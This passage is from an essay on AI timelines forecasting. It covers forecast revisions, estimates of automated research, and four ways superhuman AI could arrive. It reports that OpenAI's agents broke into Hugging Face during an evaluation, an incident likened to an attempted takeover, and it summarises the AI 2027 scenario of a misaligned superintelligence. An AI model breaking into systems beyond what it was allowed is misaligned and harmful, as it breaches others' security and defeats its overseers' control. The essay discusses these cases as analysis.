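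Forecasts of progress in mathematics were also too slow. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported a median forecast of 60 per cent that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. If the proof of the Riemann hypothesis stands, AI reached that milestone about a year after the forecast.

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress (*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026). He found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic, and he suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months.

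That rule of thumb is useful for a period in which AI happened to improve very fast, when the most excited forecasters look best whether they had good reasons or always say the same thing. The rule is also imprecise. Anthropic predicted in early 2025 that "powerful AI" would arrive by about early 2027, a forecast that Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* described as unlikely. Stretching those two years by a factor of up to three gives any date from early 2027 to early 2031.

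### The revisions of November 2026

Several prominent forecasters moved their dates sharply in November, mainly because of a report on the pace of research at Anthropic. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company and reported on November 5 that AI development there, measured by scores on well-specified tests, was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years. METR would not have been surprised by any speedup from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration.

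Lifland and colleagues conclude that AI itself is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which fits the calculation 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74. The same calculation on METR's range gives 1.2 to 2.4. If labor has only a third of the weight in research and computing power has the rest, researchers would have to be about five times as productive to speed up overall progress by a factor of 1.7 (1.7³ ≈ 4.9). In the group's own model, the probability of such a speed-up by November had been less than 4 per cent, even with the most aggressive settings.

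They then estimated when SAR would arrive in several ways:

| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing ideas and experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research that AI has automated | late 2027 |
| Extend the growing benefit to researchers of each point on Epoch's index | July or December 2027 |
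| Extend employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them | mid-2028 |
| Keep only those runs of their model that reach a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The last method gives a later date if the runs must also match a smaller speed-up of 1.2 in May. The agreement between the methods is weaker support for these dates because much of the evidence comes from Anthropic. If the company's employees overrate AI's help, or if its progress on tests overstates its progress at research, several of the dates would be too early. Outsiders also can't check the most important evidence, because Anthropic redacted it. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the redacted evidence could have helped competitors.

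The group's forecasts have moved by years in both directions. At the end of 2025, The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, had moved his prediction to around 2030, and that the group's model put superintelligence at 2034. By January 2026, Lifland's median for AGI had moved from 2031 to 2035. In April, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his date for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, Lifland's median for SAR moved from about 2030 to 2027. Forecasters should revise in both directions as evidence comes in, but dates that change by years within twelve months should have wide error bars.

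Others made similar changes. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Paul Christiano (2026), who helped invent RLHF and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, expects AI to improve much faster within a year or two, as it automates AI research "the way it already has maths". In *'I was seriously wrong'*, Croxton (2026) reported for Defense One on November 19 that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027, and gave faster research as the reason.

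All these revisions came before Alpöge announced the Riemann proof on November 20, so the proof can't have caused them, though the earlier mathematical results may have contributed. The institute's panel answered before OpenAI announced the first of its big results in May, so the panel's forecast of 2050 reflects none of these results.

Zvi Mowshowitz thinks many of these people were catching up with evidence they should have taken seriously months earlier. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of SAR in 2027 below 50 per cent, "but not so far under", and worries that some people now treat a possibility as the expected outcome.

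In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that forecasters are looking at the wrong data, because records of real work inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks than METR's tests suggest. He writes that the length of task OpenAI's systems could handle in practice, at an 80 per cent success rate, grew far more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or an extended METR trend would predict. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has not released comparable detail, whereas the forecasters who expect SAR in 2027 rely heavily on evidence from that company, so both could be right about the companies they describe.

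Lifland and colleagues forecast SAR in 2027, but they also want companies to pause. If companies heed their warning and slow down, the forecast will go untested.

### Four forms the transition could take

Forecast dates give little information about what people would notice. The first signs would differ across four accounts of the transition, and from one observer to another. Advocates of these accounts describe some of the signs, and the rest follow from the mechanism each account proposes.

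| Form | Ordinary person's first sign | Outside expert's first sign | Government's first sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, through automated research | A startling product, weaker than what the company already uses | Hints that research has sped up | Private briefings or stolen secrets |
| Smooth | Tools that improve every few months and soon feel normal | New results in their own field | A steady rise in investment and electricity demand |
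| Slow diffusion | Little change at work for years | High test scores from products that still fail in practice | Productivity figures that barely move |
| Field by field | Depends on the person's job | A sudden change in one field and little in the next | One agency in trouble while others see no problem |

#### A fast change inside a company

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Kokotajlo, Alexander and three others, describes a company whose AI takes over more and more of its research. By the end of 2027 the company has built a superintelligence that doesn't share its makers' goals. The company's staff are the first to understand what they have. Senior officials hear about it in the spring of 2027. The public gets a cheaper, weaker version that summer and learns about its dangerous successor from a leak in the autumn. In this scenario, the AI's superiority is obvious to a few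 hundred people before it has large effects, while nearly everyone else learns of the superiority and the effects at about the same time.

The psychologist Gary Marcus dismissed the scenario as "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo", according to The Independent. Any story this detailed is unlikely to come true as written. Ten independent details that are each 80 per cent likely have an 11 per cent chance of all being right. Lifland acknowledged in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vague statements are more likely to be true, but said that working through specific events is useful even if a particular one is improbable.

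The early predictions in AI 2027 held up well. An outside review, *Checking in on AI-2027*, found that every prediction it examined for August 2025 had essentially come true by the end of September, though these were the easiest to check. The AI 2027 team later gave a less generous assessment, estimating that progress was running at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, largely because of benchmarks and data centers. AI's boost to research, which drives the scenario, was only 17 per cent of what they had predicted. In November they estimated from METR's report that the AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. Either AI began helping researchers very suddenly or at least one of these estimates is poor. The model's difficulty in matching both May and November suggests that some of the change may be real.

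AI politics in 2026 has been more public than in the scenario. Researchers and company leaders have warned openly that superintelligence may be near, and politicians have responded before any system is plainly superior to humans in every area. After Alexandr Wang's warning in November, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. But members of Congress may be alarmed without knowing much about what the companies have built.

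#### A smooth change

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, described a milder version in his essay *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025). He wrote that the takeoff had already started and that people would adapt because "wonders become routine, and then table stakes." He described progress as a smooth exponential curve, which looks vertical to someone looking ahead and flat to someone looking back. On this account, people could see AI's superiority at every stage, but there might never be a moment when they all noticed it, because they would already be using the last impressive system when the next one appeared.

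Altman expected systems that could produce novel insights to arrive in 2026, and that year's mathematical results easily meet this description. He thought robots able to do tasks in the real world might arrive in 2027, and Anthropic's demonstrations are at least a start. Polls also fit his account of how people react. Americans have noticed that AI is improving fast, but many still don't think it reasons better than they do.

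AI progress could be smooth and still too fast for people to keep up with. If the length of tasks AI can do doubles every four months, it grows 512-fold during a three-year training course. A student could enroll when AI is a minor help in her profession and graduate when it can do most of the work.

The change has not always been gentle. In July, during an evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Christiano argues that the break-in went almost the way an attempted AI takeover would, although the agents were not aiming for a complete takeover. An incident like this can make an ability obvious through its effects, even if earlier improvements on a chart alarmed few people.

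#### Slow diffusion

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor deny that superior ability would transform society quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish inventing a method from building products, adopting them, and reorganizing work around them. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners gained little from replacing the steam engine with an electric motor until they also redesigned the building and the way people worked in it. Hospitals and courts would have even better reasons to adopt AI slowly, since their mistakes can ruin lives.

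If they are right, AI might win every fair comparison for years while most people's jobs stayed much the same. Its superiority would be obvious in tests long before its effects were, and many people would reasonably ask why it made so little difference. The modest effect of AI-written code on software releases in 2026 is consistent with this. Naam's data on work inside AI companies also supports their account, because those companies have more reason than anyone to use AI well.

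Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will be greatly superior in every field. They predicted that it would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams, at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The forecasting prediction now looks doubtful. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says specialized AI forecasters equal or beat top humans on traditional forecasting questions, in tests that include the Metaculus Cup. Ordinary chatbots are about six months behind them. The trend is against the prediction, but it could still hold on a strict reading, because equalling the best people isn't the same as clearly outperforming a good team.

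Their larger argument doesn't depend on forecasting. It is weakest for AI research, where the same company may invent a training method, build it into a product and use that product, without needing approval from an outside body such as a hospital committee. A company could therefore have superhuman AI researchers while businesses in the rest of the economy were still deciding whether to buy the previous year's model.

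#### One field after another

AI may also pass people in one field after another, with no single year in which it passes them overall. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* suggests the dates could differ even within software. On programming tasks that are easy and cheap to check, AI's time horizon seems to be about 20 times as long as on METR's tests, while Redwood had expected it to be only four times as long. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, it is a half to a third as long as on METR's tests.

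Together these figures imply that AI can handle tasks 40 to 60 times longer in the work that is easiest to check than in ordinary company work, a gap of between five and six doublings. At four months per doubling, AI would be able to do checkable software tasks of a given length almost two years before it could do everyday tasks of that length in the same industry. Redwood doesn't think the gap between METR's tests and company work is growing quickly, but Naam thinks the gap between forecasts and real work is growing quickly, so the delay might be longer.

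Forecasting shows what it can look like to people in a field when AI overtakes them. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, describes a prediction-market conference where everyone was talking about AI forecasters. One founder said his system had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. Alexander believes such claims and thinks people should have expected profits to be the sign that AI had overtaken human forecasters. But people whose systems lost money are less likely to mention it at a conference, so the benchmark results are better evidence.

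Even within forecasting, AI may not surpass humans on every kind of question at the same time. About a year earlier, AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how a Democratic victory would affect the chance of a stock-market crash. Experts who spoke to Astral Codex Ten thought AI was still below the top superforecasters on these questions. The answers are harder to check because nobody can observe what would have followed an election result that didn't happen.

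In other fields, people may never agree on when AI surpassed humans. Mowshowitz's *AI #196*, published in late November, reported the shortened Riemann proof and also called AIs "remarkably bad" at writing. But trained writers had preferred a fine-tuned model's imitations of famous authors, at least in page-long passages. A mathematician and a novelist could therefore disagree about whether AI is obviously superior, and both could be right about their own field.

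As of December 2026, this account fits the record best, though it partly overlaps with the others. AI has surpassed nearly everyone in some kinds of mathematics but still falls short of an employee's standard in much office work. The account doesn't rule out a fast change later, because if AI research were among the next fields in which AI surpassed people, the remaining fields could follow much more quickly.

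### Systems the public has not seen

Under any of these accounts, the strongest system might exist for months before outsiders knew about it. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI counts only AI that is on sale, so a company could be using a much better system internally while the panel correctly answered that AGI didn't exist.

Companies keep stronger systems to themselves for a time. Alpöge, for example, used an unreleased Claude for the Riemann proof. Google has also begun to talk about AI improving its successors. *2027*, a post on a personal blog by The Random Archivist, quotes Google's co-founder Sergey Brin saying on October 14 that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", meaning recursive self-improvement. Two weeks later, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that AI was already helping the company train and release models faster.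 Neither remark shows how good Google's internal systems are.

Independent evaluators can see more, but only what a company allows. Anthropic shared unpublished material with METR for its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its claim that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. According to Mother Jones, Anthropic has since said it will give six METR staff access similar to that of its employees. Even insiders may not find the change obvious, since McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but said it was "hard to say exactly how much".

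A company can sometimes show what an AI system can do without releasing it. Everyone learned from the Riemann proof that Anthropic had a model able to do extraordinary mathematics, because other people could run the checks themselves. A company whose AI had become extraordinarily good at business strategy or political persuasion would have no such proof to publish, and it might do better by keeping quiet.
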